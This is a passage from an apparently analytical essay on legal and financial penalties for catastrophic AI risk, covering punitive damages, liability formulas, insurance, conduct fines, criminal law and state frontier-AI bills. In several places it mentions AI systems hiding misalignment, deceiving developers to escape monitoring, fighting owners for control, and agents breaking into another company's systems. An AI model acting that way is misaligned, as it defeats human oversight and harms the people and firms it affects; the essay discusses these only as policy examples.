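In the first two rows, the developer's expected payment again rises with the possible harm. If containment cut that harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, the expected payment would fall by $9 billion, whereas under ordinary liability it would not fall at all. In the other two rows, the developer's assets cap the award itself. The award avoids this cap only if the ratio of near misses to catastrophes is at least the ratio of the catastrophe's harm to the developer's assets, which is twenty to one for plan B.

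Extinction is harder to charge for. If extinction is valued at roughly $80 quadrillion, a one-in-a-million chance of it is an expected loss of $80 billion, and the rule works if a near miss is at least 16% likely. A 0.1% chance is an expected loss of $80 trillion, which no developer could pay even if a near miss were certain.

### Will there be a near miss to punish?

Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if developers don't expect warnings, though he sees no strong reason to think that warnings will be rare. In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect them. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson argues that this requires so many things to happen in the right order that for every such disaster there should be many more cases where a system tries to hide its plans and fails,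 or breaks free but can't do much damage.

This is persuasive for systems that fail clumsily, but much less so for a system clever enough to wait. Weil himself says the clinical-trial system in his example could have done far more harm if it had concealed its misalignment until it had a better opportunity. The developers of such a system might see no small accidents. There would also be little warning if a model helped somebody release a dangerous virus on the first attempt.

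Developers could also make near misses rarer without making catastrophes rarer, for instance by training a system to avoid the kind of small deception that leads to lawsuits. Under Weil's formula, a developer that halves the expected small harms but leaves the large risk unchanged saves nothing in punitive damages, because CT halves and each remaining award doubles. This holds only until awards reach the ceiling. Under plan B, cutting the chance of a near miss from 10% to 2% saves nothing, but cutting it from 2% to 1% saves $5 billion. A developer that eliminates near misses altogether pays no punitive damages, however large the remaining risk.

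A developer can also avoid learning about its product's dangers. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that investigates them creates evidence for plaintiffs, and that proof of what it knew can expose it to punitive damages. A developer may even choose a riskier kind of release because harm is harder to trace. If a criminal uses a model through the developer's own service, the logs may prove it, but if anyone can download the model, victims may never be able to show which model the criminal used. Weil would charge developers for risks they should have known about, not only those they knew about. That helps, but a court will find it difficult to determine what a test would have found if nobody ran it.

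### Could a court set the award?

The $2 billion award in Weil's example is based on a probability of 0.2%. An expert who thought the probability was 0.02% would support an award of $200 million, and experts' estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of ten.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on such an estimate, even if nobody states it. A jury at least makes its estimate after a particular system has failed in a particular way, while a regulator has to write rules beforehand. He suggests testing the model to estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the chance that the system could take it and the chance that it would. These must be the chances a reasonable developer would have estimated at the time, so that juries don't punish the developer with hindsight.

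He also told Daniel Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that juries needn't be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because a developer responds to the damages it expects on average. This isn't quite true when there is a ceiling on what the developer can pay. Suppose the ceiling is $500 billion, the right award is $400 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $100 billion or $700 billion. The average award is right, but the developer expects to pay only $300 billion, because it can't pay the larger award in full.

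Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that developers would learn from such awards which risks to reduce, and thinks that some might consider good lawyers a better investment than safety measures. He also doubts that the awards, which are 200 times the victim's loss in Weil's example, are constitutional. Courts normally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Due Process Clause limits how far they can exceed the loss.

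Weil accepts that both obstacles are formidable. He replies that punitive damages exist partly because ordinary damages deter too little, a purpose that doesn't depend on malice, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement. Recklessness may also be easier to prove than he assumes. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages by arguing that it had no way to reduce a known danger. The constitutional limit is the more serious obstacle because a state legislature can't repeal it, and correcting for rare near misses would make the ratio much larger than 200.

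### Counting the danger signs

Hanson avoids asking a jury for the probability of extinction. He would make developers strictly liable and set damages by the formula

D = (M + H) × Fᵏ

where H is the harm that victims suffered and k is how many of eight conditions helped to cause it (Hanson's letter is N, which clashes with Weil's). The conditions are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent owners, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property. Legislators would choose M and F.

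If M is $10 million and F is 4, the clinical trial's $10 million of harm gives a base of $20 million. Three conditions arguably apply (agency, deception and negligent monitoring), so the damages are $20 million × 4³, or $1.28 billion. With seven conditions they would be $328 billion. With all eight they would be $1.3 trillion, which is above the developer's ceiling.

The damages rise with signs of danger, which gives developers a reason to avoid systems that have them. But the damages don't depend on how large the catastrophe could be. Containment that cut the possible harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would save the developer nothing unless it also removed one of the conditions that raise the damages.

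Weil told Filan that the formula seemed arbitrary, because it weights all eight conditions equally and many of them are matters of degree. A jury would still have to decide whether a system that had improved itself slightly was "self-improving". But he would accept a fixed formula in a statute if someone found one that tracked the risk well. An advantage of Hanson's formula is that a developer can estimate what it would owe, and people who disagree about the chance of disaster can still agree on whether a system deceived its owners. Criminal penalties for dangerous conduct could use the same conditions without waiting for an accident.

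### Turning the risk into a premium

Weil and Hanson would also make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that expects to pay out $1 billion on a policy charges at least that much, before anything has gone wrong. An executive who rounds a 0.1% risk down to zero still has to pay the premium. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues that this matters because the developers that get ahead may be the ones that underestimate the danger most.

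But a premium is based only on what the insurer would have to pay. Weil told Filan that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. A developer with that much cover would pay about $1 billion for plan A and $10 million for plan B, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The insurer would lose $10 billion in any accident above that limit, so it would have no more reason than the developer to care whether a disaster cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

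Weil proposes that the required insurance cover grow with the model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the developer could deploy it only after insuring against that loss or raising enough capital to cover it. If the regulator demanded $10 trillion of cover for plan B, the fair premium would be $10 billion, equal to the expected harm. No insurer could sell that policy, so the requirement would amount to a ban.

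The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to insure themselves up to a limit and capped their liability there, so the public bore the risk of anything worse. Trout would adapt this for AI, with strict liability for the developer alone, compulsory insurance, and a cap well above what the developer could pay by itself. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to do less without making them more careful, but society should want them to do less when the activity is plan B. Also, $200 billion could be less than the richest developers can already pay, in which case the cap would reduce the most they could be made to pay.

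Weil rejects nuclear liability law as a model for AI. He argues that lawmakers could focus mainly on compensating victims of nuclear accidents because regulators know how to make a reactor safe. Since nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

Inspections may be the more useful part of the nuclear precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sends specialised engineers to examine the plants it covers. The operators' own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by showing its ignored warnings to the board and the government regulator. In his later work, Trout recommends a similar arrangement for AI, in which one specialised insurer would cover only catastrophic risks. Ideally the developers would own it jointly, but he would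 bar them from insuring with their own subsidiaries. Such an insurer could find dangers that no premium reflects, though it would have little financial reason to look for ways to make an uninsurable disaster smaller.

### A government that charges for the risk

A government can charge for losses that no private insurer would cover. In Trout's scheme, developers above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run, and in return the government would cover their liability for a disaster. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers, about how likely various disasters were. To encourage honesty, it would pay more for answers that were more common than respondents had predicted. It could also ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee.

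If the estimates were right, the fee for plan B would be $10 billion, and containment that cut the harm to $1 trillion would lower it to $1 billion. The fee would keep rising with the harm even when the harm far exceeded the developer's assets, and it could be charged without a near miss. Those assets would only have to cover the fee, which equals the expected harm, a thousandth of the harm itself. A developer still couldn't afford the fee for a 0.1% chance of extinction.

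The fee works this way only if it reflects what each developer does. Trout criticises the old nuclear fees, which the government set at a fixed rate per unit of a plant's power output, because they gave operators no reason to be careful once they had chosen the plant's size. He recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. He mentions individual fees, but his sample survey question covers only the likelihood of a disaster from a model of a given size. A fee based on the answers would not fall if a developer contained its model better. Weil objects to taxing AI by size for this reason, and adds that a regulator able to measure each system's risk in advance could instead decide which systems to allow.

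Trout notes that governments couldn't pay damages after an existential catastrophe either. That makes the promise of compensation worthless, but it doesn't weaken the fee's effect on the developer, who has already paid it. The greater weakness is that a developer with full cover owes nothing more if disaster follows. It would have less reason to be careful when deciding how to use the system after the training run, unless the government kept inspecting the developer and could charge it again.

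### Making rivals pay the rest

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman proposes that when a developer can't pay all the damages from a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Riskier companies would owe larger shares. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance, in which insurers pay into a fund that covers claims when one of them fails.

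Suppose that plan B's developer can pay $500 billion and its rivals together can pay $1.5 trillion. A $1 trillion disaster would cost the developer $500 billion and its rivals another $500 billion in total. A $10 trillion disaster would cost the developer the same $500 billion, but its rivals would pay $1.5 trillion. Containment that cut the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would save the rivals $1 billion on average, and they might pay for some of it or press the developer to adopt it. Above $2 trillion, the rivals' penalty stops rising too, so cutting the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would save neither them nor the developer any money.

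Friedman expects the companies to watch each other, agree on safety standards and share safety tools. They understand the technology better than any regulator, so they may notice dangers that an inspector would miss. But they would need access to each other's projects, which developers have strong commercial reasons to keep secret. The shares of liability might not reward caution either, since Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, model size and revenue. He also recognises that rivals will have little to fear if courts rarely hold the first company liable, a problem that a strict liability bill would help to address.

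Companies that expect others to pay may take more risks. Friedman's preferred safeguard is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before its rivals pay, which leaves it no better off than under ordinary liability. He adds that any remaining recklessness would threaten other developers instead of the public, giving them more reason to intervene, though this holds only while those developers can pay.

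They might be unable to pay anything close to $1.5 trillion, because a disaster large enough to require their money would probably destroy much of the whole industry's value. Money from outside the industry would be more dependable. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put up money in advance, earn a high return as long as no disaster happens, and lose some or all of their money if one does. The bonds would cover only as much as investors had put in.

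## Can punishing dangerous conduct restore the missing gradient?

Most civil remedies for catastrophic risk depend on an accident, a near miss or somebody willing to cover the loss. But under safety regulation, a city can fine a hotel for having no sprinklers even if the hotel never burns down. If the state could likewise fine a developer for running plan B, with its 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion accident, it could collect the money while the developer was still solvent.

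Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified methods of enforcement by the type of penalty, who brings the case and when the state intervenes. He describes the timing in more detail in a later chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003). The state can prevent an act, for example by fencing off a reservoir to keep people from polluting it. It can punish the act itself, as when it jails someone who shoots at another person and misses. Or it can wait until harm occurs, as courts do with most accidents.

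In Shavell's example, an act has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000, and the person considering it would gain 50. If he pays only when harm occurs, he needs assets of at least 500 for the penalty to deter him, because a 10% chance of paying 500 offsets his gain of 50. If the state always penalises the act, whether or not it causes harm, he needs assets of only 50, because he is certain to pay.

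This advantage comes from the limit on what people can pay. In *The Scope of Punishment*, Garoupa and Obidzinski find that in a simple model with risk-neutral offenders, penalties for acts and penalties for harm deter equally well. A developer that could pay $10 trillion would respond the same way to a 0.1% chance of owing that sum as to a certain fine of $10 billion. The fine would deter a developer with $500 billion more than the risk of damages would, because it could pay the fine in full but only a twentieth of the damages.

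### Working out the fine

Let q be the chance that the conduct causes harm h (the earlier formulas call this chance r), and let d be the chance that the state detects the conduct. If the state fines the developer s whenever it detects the conduct, the expected fine is d × s. For this to equal the expected harm, q × h, the fine must be

s = qh/d

For plan B, q is 0.1% and h is $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If the state detects half of such projects, the fine must be $20 billion, or 4% of the developer's $500 billion ceiling.

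The fines also restore the penalty gradient. The table assumes that the state detects half the projects of each kind and imposes no penalties other than these fines.

| | Expected harm | Fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Plan B | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Plan B, with containment that cuts the harm to $1 trillion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |

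Under ordinary liability, the developer saved $0.5 billion by choosing B over A and had no financial reason to contain B. It now saves $9 billion by choosing A, and would pay up to $9 billion to contain B.

The developer has these incentives only because the fine depends on how dangerous the conduct is. If the law fined every unsafe project $20 billion, it would again have no reason to contain B or to prefer A. A single conduct offence can produce absolute deterrence, but marginal deterrence requires graded offences, with penalties that rise with the danger.

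The size of the fine depends as much on detection as on the risk. If the state detected only a tenth of projects like plan B, the fine would have to be $100 billion, and if it detected fewer than 2%, the fine would exceed the ceiling. Shavell suggests rewarding people who report violations, especially employees, who often learn of them first. A reward that raised detection from 10% to 50% would cut the necessary fine from $100 billion to $20 billion.

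A government can also collect a fine for dangerous conduct before an accident destroys most of the company's value. A developer worth $1 trillion might have only $300 billion left for its victims after a disaster, but before one it could sell shares to pay a $20 billion fine.

### Where the ceiling binds again

The largest harm that a fine can fully reflect is the one for which qh/d equals the ceiling C, which is

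h = dC/q

With q at 0.1% and d at one half, this is $250 trillion, or about two years of world economic output. A harm-based penalty stops rising at $500 billion, even if the court is certain to find the developer liable, so the conduct offence extends the range 500-fold.

The extension is smaller when a disaster is more likely. If plan B had a 5% chance of going wrong, the fine would have to be $1 trillion, twice what the developer could pay. At that probability, the fine stops rising once the harm reaches $5 trillion. A developer whose project had a 5% chance of causing a $10 trillion accident would therefore owe no more if the chance were 50%.

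If extinction is valued at roughly $80 quadrillion, the fine reaches the ceiling when the chance of extinction is about one in 320,000, so projects with a one-in-100,000 chance and a one-in-ten chance would carry the same fine. Valuing each life at $1 million instead of $10 million raises the threshold only to one in 32,000.

Even above these thresholds, the fine can deter a developer from going ahead. A 50% chance of losing $500 billion outweighs any gain below $250 billion. Under harm-based liability, a developer with a 5% chance of an accident would expect to lose only $25 billion, so many more projects would be worth the risk. The state could also space its fines according to the developer's gains, which are usually far smaller than the harm. But if the developer expects to gain more than $250 billion from a project, neither approach works, and the state would have to stop it beforehand.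 Shavell likewise favours prevention when penalties are too weak, as with the fence around the reservoir.

### Prison for the conduct

The same change greatly increases expected prison sentences, which economists would normally use only after fines reach their limit. Suppose the law imposes forty years on an executive whose project causes a catastrophe, and the project has a 0.1% chance of causing one. The expected sentence is 0.04 years, or about 15 days. If the law instead imposes five years for running the project, and the state convicts half of the executives who do so, the expected sentence is two and a half years. A sentence imposed only after a catastrophe would have to last 2,500 years to match that.

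An executive who would give up $10 million to avoid a year in prison would treat this threat as a loss of $25 million. That could outweigh an ordinary bonus, though probably not a large shareholding in a company that expects to win the race.

Prison sentences reach their effective maximum sooner than fines do. If sentences are proportional to expected harm and plan B carries five years, a project with a 0.5% chance of the same accident carries twenty-five. That is the rest of a sixty-year-old executive's expected life, so a longer sentence for a 5% chance would add no further punishment. Legislators could set the sentences closer together, but each increase would then offset a smaller gain from choosing the more dangerous project.

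Punishing the conduct also means imprisoning people whose projects never hurt anyone. Suppose a thousand executives run projects like plan B. On average one causes a catastrophe, and if he survives to stand trial he serves forty years. Under the conduct offence, 500 executives serve five years each, or 2,500 years in total. But if the threat of five years deters all thousand, nobody goes to prison. Polinsky and Shavell favour punishing only people who break a standard because, in their model, a long enough sentence deters every violation and the state never has to impose it. They assume that courts make no mistakes, an assumption that matters more when the penalty is prison.

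### Is dangerous AI development like drunk driving?

In a September 2026 article for Common Dreams, the economist Dean Baker argues that the law should treat AI companies that test their systems without appropriate safeguards the way it treats drunk drivers. It jails drunk drivers, he says, because they greatly increase the chance of an accident.

Baker's analogy is drunk driving, which is a conduct offence, but he also wants companies to be fully liable for any harm they cause and says executives should pay heavily "if they mess up". He sets extinction aside and discusses more ordinary disasters, such as an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls or falsifies clinical trial data. A rich developer could pay for many such accidents, so damages would already give it a reason to prevent them. A conduct offence would add much more deterrence in the catastrophic cases he leaves out.

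Drunk driving also has a long record of accidents, which catastrophic AI risk lacks. In *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?*, Levitt and Porter (2001) estimated the danger using only data on fatal crashes, from the mix of drivers in two-car collisions. Suppose one driver in ten has been drinking. If drinking made no difference, about 1% of fatal two-car crashes would involve two drinkers, 18% one drinker and 81% none. If drinkers were thirteen times as likely to cause a crash, the shares would be about 6%, 57% and 37%. Researchers can therefore use the observed shares to estimate the danger without knowing how many drinkers were on the road.

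Levitt and Porter found that legally drunk drivers were thirteen times as dangerous as sober ones and imposed a cost on other people of at least 30 cents a mile. Making them bear this cost would take a punishment equivalent to a fine of $8,000 per arrest. In the formula s = qh/d, the expected harm, qh, is 30 cents a mile and the sanction, s, is $8,000, which implies that d is roughly one arrest for every 27,000 miles people drive drunk.

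The chance of harm on any one drunk drive was tiny. Levitt told HealthDay (2001) that a drunk driver had about a one-in-5-million chance of a fatal accident per mile, or one in 500,000 for a ten-mile trip. Plan B is 500 times more likely to end in disaster than that trip. Researchers could measure the risk of drunk driving because people do it so often. Fatal crashes killed about 40,000 Americans a year at the time, and alcohol was a factor in 30% of them, according to the US National Science Foundation.

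No comparable count is possible for plan B. A statistician would need to see about 3,000 similar projects finish without an accident to be 95% confident that the chance of one was below 0.1%. Only a handful of companies develop frontier systems, and each new system differs from the last. Smaller failures will provide some data, but using them to estimate the chance of a catastrophe requires a theory of how small failures lead to catastrophes.

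The police can also estimate how dangerous a driver is by measuring alcohol. Ben Hansen, an economist at the University of Oregon, has proposed penalties that rise with a driver's level of impairment, just as speeding fines rise with speed. According to the University of Oregon, research shows that many drivers caught once avoid driving drunk again because they fear a heavier punishment. This is encouraging evidence about penalties for conduct, but it concerns people who stopped offending and doesn't show that drivers who continued drank any less. A regulator could measure a developer's computing power as easily as the police measure alcohol, but nobody has established how the risk of catastrophe rises with computing power.

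The analogy supports punishing people who take unreasonable risks with strangers' lives, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The law already does this outside traffic offences, including through general endangerment offences. But the analogy doesn't show how to set the penalty. If experts' estimates of the risk from plan B ranged from 0.01% to 1%, the formula would give fines from $2 billion to $200 billion.

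### What the state has to know

A court can set damages by examining the harm that occurred. To set a fine for conduct equal to the expected harm, the state must estimate both how likely harm is and how large it would be. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003) identifies this as the main drawback of such fines.

He illustrates it elsewhere with an exposed live wire. If the state doesn't know how likely anyone is to step on the wire, a penalty for causing an injury works better than a penalty for leaving it exposed. Penalizing harm works worse than controlling the conduct if the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users don't. They would ignore a penalty for a harm they didn't expect, so the state should restrict the insecticide or warn them.

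An AI developer knows far more than a regulator about its own tests and containment, but the regulator may know more about how criminals plan to misuse AI, or about accidents that other developers have reported in confidence. Perhaps neither has a reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

The state needs less information to forbid plan B than to charge for its risk. Suppose B earns the developer $5 billion more than A, and society's extra gain from B, before counting the risk, is also $5 billion. Since A has an expected harm of $1 billion, B is worse for society if its expected harm exceeds $6 billion. A disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, so B is worse if its chance of causing one is above 0.06%. An expert who puts that chance at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10% disagree a hundredfold about the right fine, but both should support the ban.

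The fine for breaking a ban doesn't have to be exact either, but it should be well above the gain. In Shavell's example, an act earns the offender $1,000 and does $1 million of harm. If the court estimates the gain at $950 and sets the fine at that amount, the offender still profits by $50.

Graded offences also require the state to rank projects by danger. It needs to know that plan B is more harmful than plan A, but not how much more. The fine for B must exceed the fine for A by more than the developer would gain by switching from A to B. Experts who can't agree on the probability of harm may still agree that a system with no means of shutting it down is more dangerous than the same system with one.

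Shavell observes that safety regulators mostly limit their rules to what they know. They require a hotel to install sprinklers and mark its exits, which are clearly worthwhile and easy to check, but don't usually regulate how much wood it keeps in the basement. An AI regulator could begin the same way, for instance by penalising a developer that skips a required test, although writing and enforcing such rules has its own problems.

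### When one rule covers different projects

Even a good rule will suit some projects better than others. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell considers parties who could cause different amounts of harm. Each party knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the distribution, so it sets one standard of care for everyone. The best single standard suits the average risk, so parties who pose less risk have to take too much care, and parties who pose more take too little.

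Liability lets each party choose its own level of care, but the limit on its assets weakens its incentive to be careful. To compare liability with regulation, suppose that every project starts with a 0.1% chance of an accident and that each halving of the chance costs $100 million. The regulator sets its standard for an accident that does $10 trillion of harm, and the developer can pay at most $500 billion.

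| Possible harm | Halvings that are worthwhile | Halvings under liability | Halvings under the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| $1 trillion | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| $10 trillion | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| $100 trillion | 9 | 2 | 6 |

For the $50 billion project, the standard wastes $600 million preventing less than $50 million of expected harm, while liability produces the right result. For the $10 trillion project, the standard costs the developer $400 million more than it would spend under liability, but prevents another $2.3 billion of expected harm. Shavell concludes that regulation does better when parties have few assets or are unlikely to face a lawsuit, or when the risks they pose are similar, and that liability does better otherwise.

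He also finds that using both is often best. Liability can lead the more dangerous parties to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard for everyone. But this works only if liability is a strong enough incentive. In the table, it never leads anyone to make more than two halvings, so it adds nothing to a standard of six halvings. The regulator would do better to confine that standard to projects that could cause harm far above the ceiling.

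### Where penalties for harm still work better

The main advantage of a harm-based penalty is that it uses what developers know. Suppose two projects could each cause $100 billion of harm, which either developer could pay. One developer knows its chance of an accident is 1%, and the other, which has much better containment, knows its chance is 0.01%. The regulator can't tell the projects apart and assumes 0.5% for both.

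The regulator detects the conduct half the time and sets a fine of $1 billion, so each developer expects to pay $500 million. Under strict liability, the careless developer would expect to pay $1 billion and the careful one $10 million, amounts equal to the harm each is expected to cause. If each project were worth $200 million, liability would stop the dangerous one and allow the safe one, but the fine would stop both. Shavell (2010) makes the same point about taxes on risky activities in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*. A tax usually can't reflect everything that affects the expected harm, while liability doesn't require the state to estimate it.

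Liability also gives a developer that can pay damages a reason to investigate its own risks. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to find dangers and test for them before release. A conduct offence could discourage this research if it applied only to developers that knew about a danger, because a developer that ran no tests could say it hadn't known.

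When the possible harm far exceeds the maximum penalty, the developer's knowledge is much less useful, because the penalty gives the developer little reason to act on it.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists two further considerations, the chance that the injurer never faces a lawsuit and the cost of running the system. Victims of AI accidents may well decide not to sue. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage rather than sue, according to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. A public prosecutor wouldn't depend on the victim's commercial interests, but the state could use prosecutors to penalize harm as well as dangerous conduct.

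Punishing only after harm occurs is usually cheaper, because most dangerous acts don't cause any. Shavell guesses that courts would have at least a thousand times as many cases if they tried to penalise every act that could lead to an ordinary accident. The number of cases is a strong objection to fining everyone who leaves ice on a pavement, but a weak one to penalising dangerous conduct by frontier developers, because there are only a few of them to inspect.

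If the state uses both kinds of penalty, it has to avoid charging twice for the same risk. Damages already cover harm up to the ceiling, so the fine for conduct should cover only the harm above it:

s = q(h − C)/d

Plan A then carries no fine, because the developer could pay for the whole accident. For plan B, the fine is $19 billion instead of $20 billion. The developer expects to pay $9.5 billion in fines and $0.5 billion in damages, which together equal the expected harm.

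## How steeply do penalties rise in existing law and in AI bills?

Criminal law has long punished people for creating danger, so legislators who want graded offences for AI developers could copy existing laws. In most of these laws, penalties rise steeply with the offender's state of mind but much less with the size of the danger. They tend to stop rising once the danger could kill one person or meets the definition of a catastrophe.

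### Endangering one person or a whole city

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state criminal law. Under the Code, someone who recklessly puts another person in danger of death or serious injury commits a misdemeanour, even if nobody gets hurt, and faces up to a year in jail. A person is reckless if they knowingly take a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

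The Code has separate offences for catastrophes, such as explosions, floods, collapsing buildings and releases of poison gas. A person who causes one faces up to ten years if they did so knowingly or on purpose, and up to five if they did so recklessly. But only risking a catastrophe recklessly is a misdemeanour, with the same one-year maximum as endangering one person. Someone who risks an explosion by storing explosives recklessly therefore faces the same maximum whether the explosion could kill one night watchman or everyone in a block of flats.

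After a disaster, prosecutors can also charge each death as manslaughter, or as murder if the offender showed extreme indifference to human life, so the maximum sentence rises from one year before a disaster to life afterward. The drafters could have used the decades in between to set heavier penalties for greater risks.

Some states raise the maximum penalty for more severe risks, but only to a limited extent. In Pennsylvania, recklessly endangering another person carries up to two years in prison, and recklessly risking a catastrophe carries up to seven. There is no higher grade, so the maximum is the same whether the catastrophe would have threatened a hundred people or a hundred million. New York divides reckless endangerment into two grades. Creating a substantial risk of serious injury carries less than a year, and creating a grave risk of death carries up to seven years if the offender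 showed depraved indifference to human life. Neither grade depends on how many people were at risk.

Federal environmental statutes set penalties mainly by what the offender knew. Under the Clean Air Act, a person who releases a hazardous pollutant and puts someone else in imminent danger of death faces up to one year in prison if he was negligent, and up to fifteen if he knew about the danger, an offence called knowing endangerment. The Clean Water Act and the federal hazardous-waste law contain similar offences, also with a maximum of fifteen years for an individual and a $1 million fine for a company. The maximum is the same whether the offender endangers one worker or everyone who drinks from a reservoir.

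Even if Congress extended knowing endangerment to AI, it would be hard to prove against a developer running plan B, which has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The offence requires a person to know that he is putting someone in imminent danger, and an executive who accepts the 0.1% figure thinks he almost certainly isn't. The offence suits a high risk to one person much better than a small risk to millions.

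Courts can fine a company more than the $1 million limit. A general federal statute allows fines of up to twice what the offender gained from the crime, or twice what the victims lost, if either amount is higher than the limit. The rule about gains comes close to Stigler's condition, in which penalties rise with the offender's takings. If a crime earned a developer $5 billion, the fine could reach $10 billion even if no accident occurred. But the rule counts only money the developer has already made, so one that has spent billions on a system it hasn't yet sold may have gained nothing. Prosecutors also have to prove the gain to a jury, and a judge can set the rule aside if the calculation would unduly prolong sentencing.

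The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, has more steps. Someone who deliberately breaks into a computer and causes damage faces up to one year in prison for a first offence, even if he was not reckless about the damage. Recklessness raises the maximum to five years, and intending the damage raises it to ten. In both cases the hacking must also have caused a listed harm, such as $5,000 of losses in a year, a physical injury or damage to ten computers. A hacker who intends the damage faces up to twenty years if he also recklessly causes a serious injury, and up to life if he recklessly causes a death.

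The first step is at $5,000 and the last is at one death, so the maximum penalty stops rising there. Judges can sentence below the maximum, and federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for larger losses. But after a 2015 revision, the top step in the guidelines' table covered every loss above $550 million. A $10 billion accident under plan A and a $10 trillion accident under plan B would both be on that step.

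The Act also requires a person with a guilty mind. If an AI agent breaks into another company's network without being told to, perhaps nobody at the developer intended it.

### A $1 million fine for a $1 billion risk

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are state laws written specifically for frontier developers. All three require a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

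*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), a state law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), uses the same thresholds.

The penalties are much smaller. A large developer in California faces up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists almost the same violations for New York, but the maximum rises to $3 million for each violation after the first. Illinois uses New York's amounts and adds a penalty for skipping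 an independent audit.

A $1 million fine is 0.1% of the $1 billion in damage that counts as catastrophic, and a $3 million fine is 0.3%. The smallest company covered by the large-developer rules earns $1 million in revenue in about 18 hours.

All of these are conduct offences, so the state can collect the fine while the developer is solvent. The fine is supposed to depend on the severity of the violation, but with a maximum of $1 million, the fines for the mildest and gravest first violations can't differ by more than $1 million. Suppose a developer is certain that the state will catch it, and that it would pay nothing for a trivial breach of its framework and the full $1 million for a highly dangerous one. It would still choose the dangerous breach if that earned it more than $1 million extra, and plan B earns $5 billion more than plan A.

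The maximum penalty rises more for repeating a violation than for committing a worse one. In New York and Illinois, the maximum triples after the first violation, even if the second is less dangerous. Illinois also imposes a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, which would take almost three years to reach $1 million.

The reporting rules have the same problem. In Illinois, a developer must report both catastrophes and near misses in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The maximum fine for hiding either one is $1 million for a first violation. If disclosure would cost the developer more than $1 million in lost business, the fine alone isn't enough to make it report.

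The penalty for breaking the framework has a different weakness, because the developer writes the framework. The Illinois law requires developers to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and allows them to use several tiers. These tiers could give regulators a scale of danger, but the maximum fine is the same whichever tier a model crosses without the promised safeguards. A developer can also reduce its exposure by promising less. If it promises to shut down any model that passes a certain threshold and then doesn't, it has broken the law. A competitor that also keeps such a model running may not have, if it promised only to "review" it.

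Earlier versions of these laws had larger penalties. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The same committee's analysis of an earlier version put the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 people, so legislators both widened the definition of a catastrophe and cut the fine.

New York gave up more when it amended its RAISE Act. BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, describes an earlier version with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also prohibited developers from deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damages. A developer could therefore be penalized for running a dangerous project, whatever it had written in its own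 framework. The current list of violations doesn't include deploying such a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, closer to California's. Even $30 million would have been a small fraction of plan B's extra profit, but the ban would have given legislators an offence to attach heavier penalties to later.

The state laws are mainly meant to get information from developers, which makes other penalties more effective by raising the chance of detection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, and that it protects whistleblowers more than California does. Illinois law also leaves other legal duties in place, so victims can still sue for damages. But information about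 a dangerous project changes the developer's incentives only if someone can then stop the project or penalise it heavily.

### Europe's percentage of turnover

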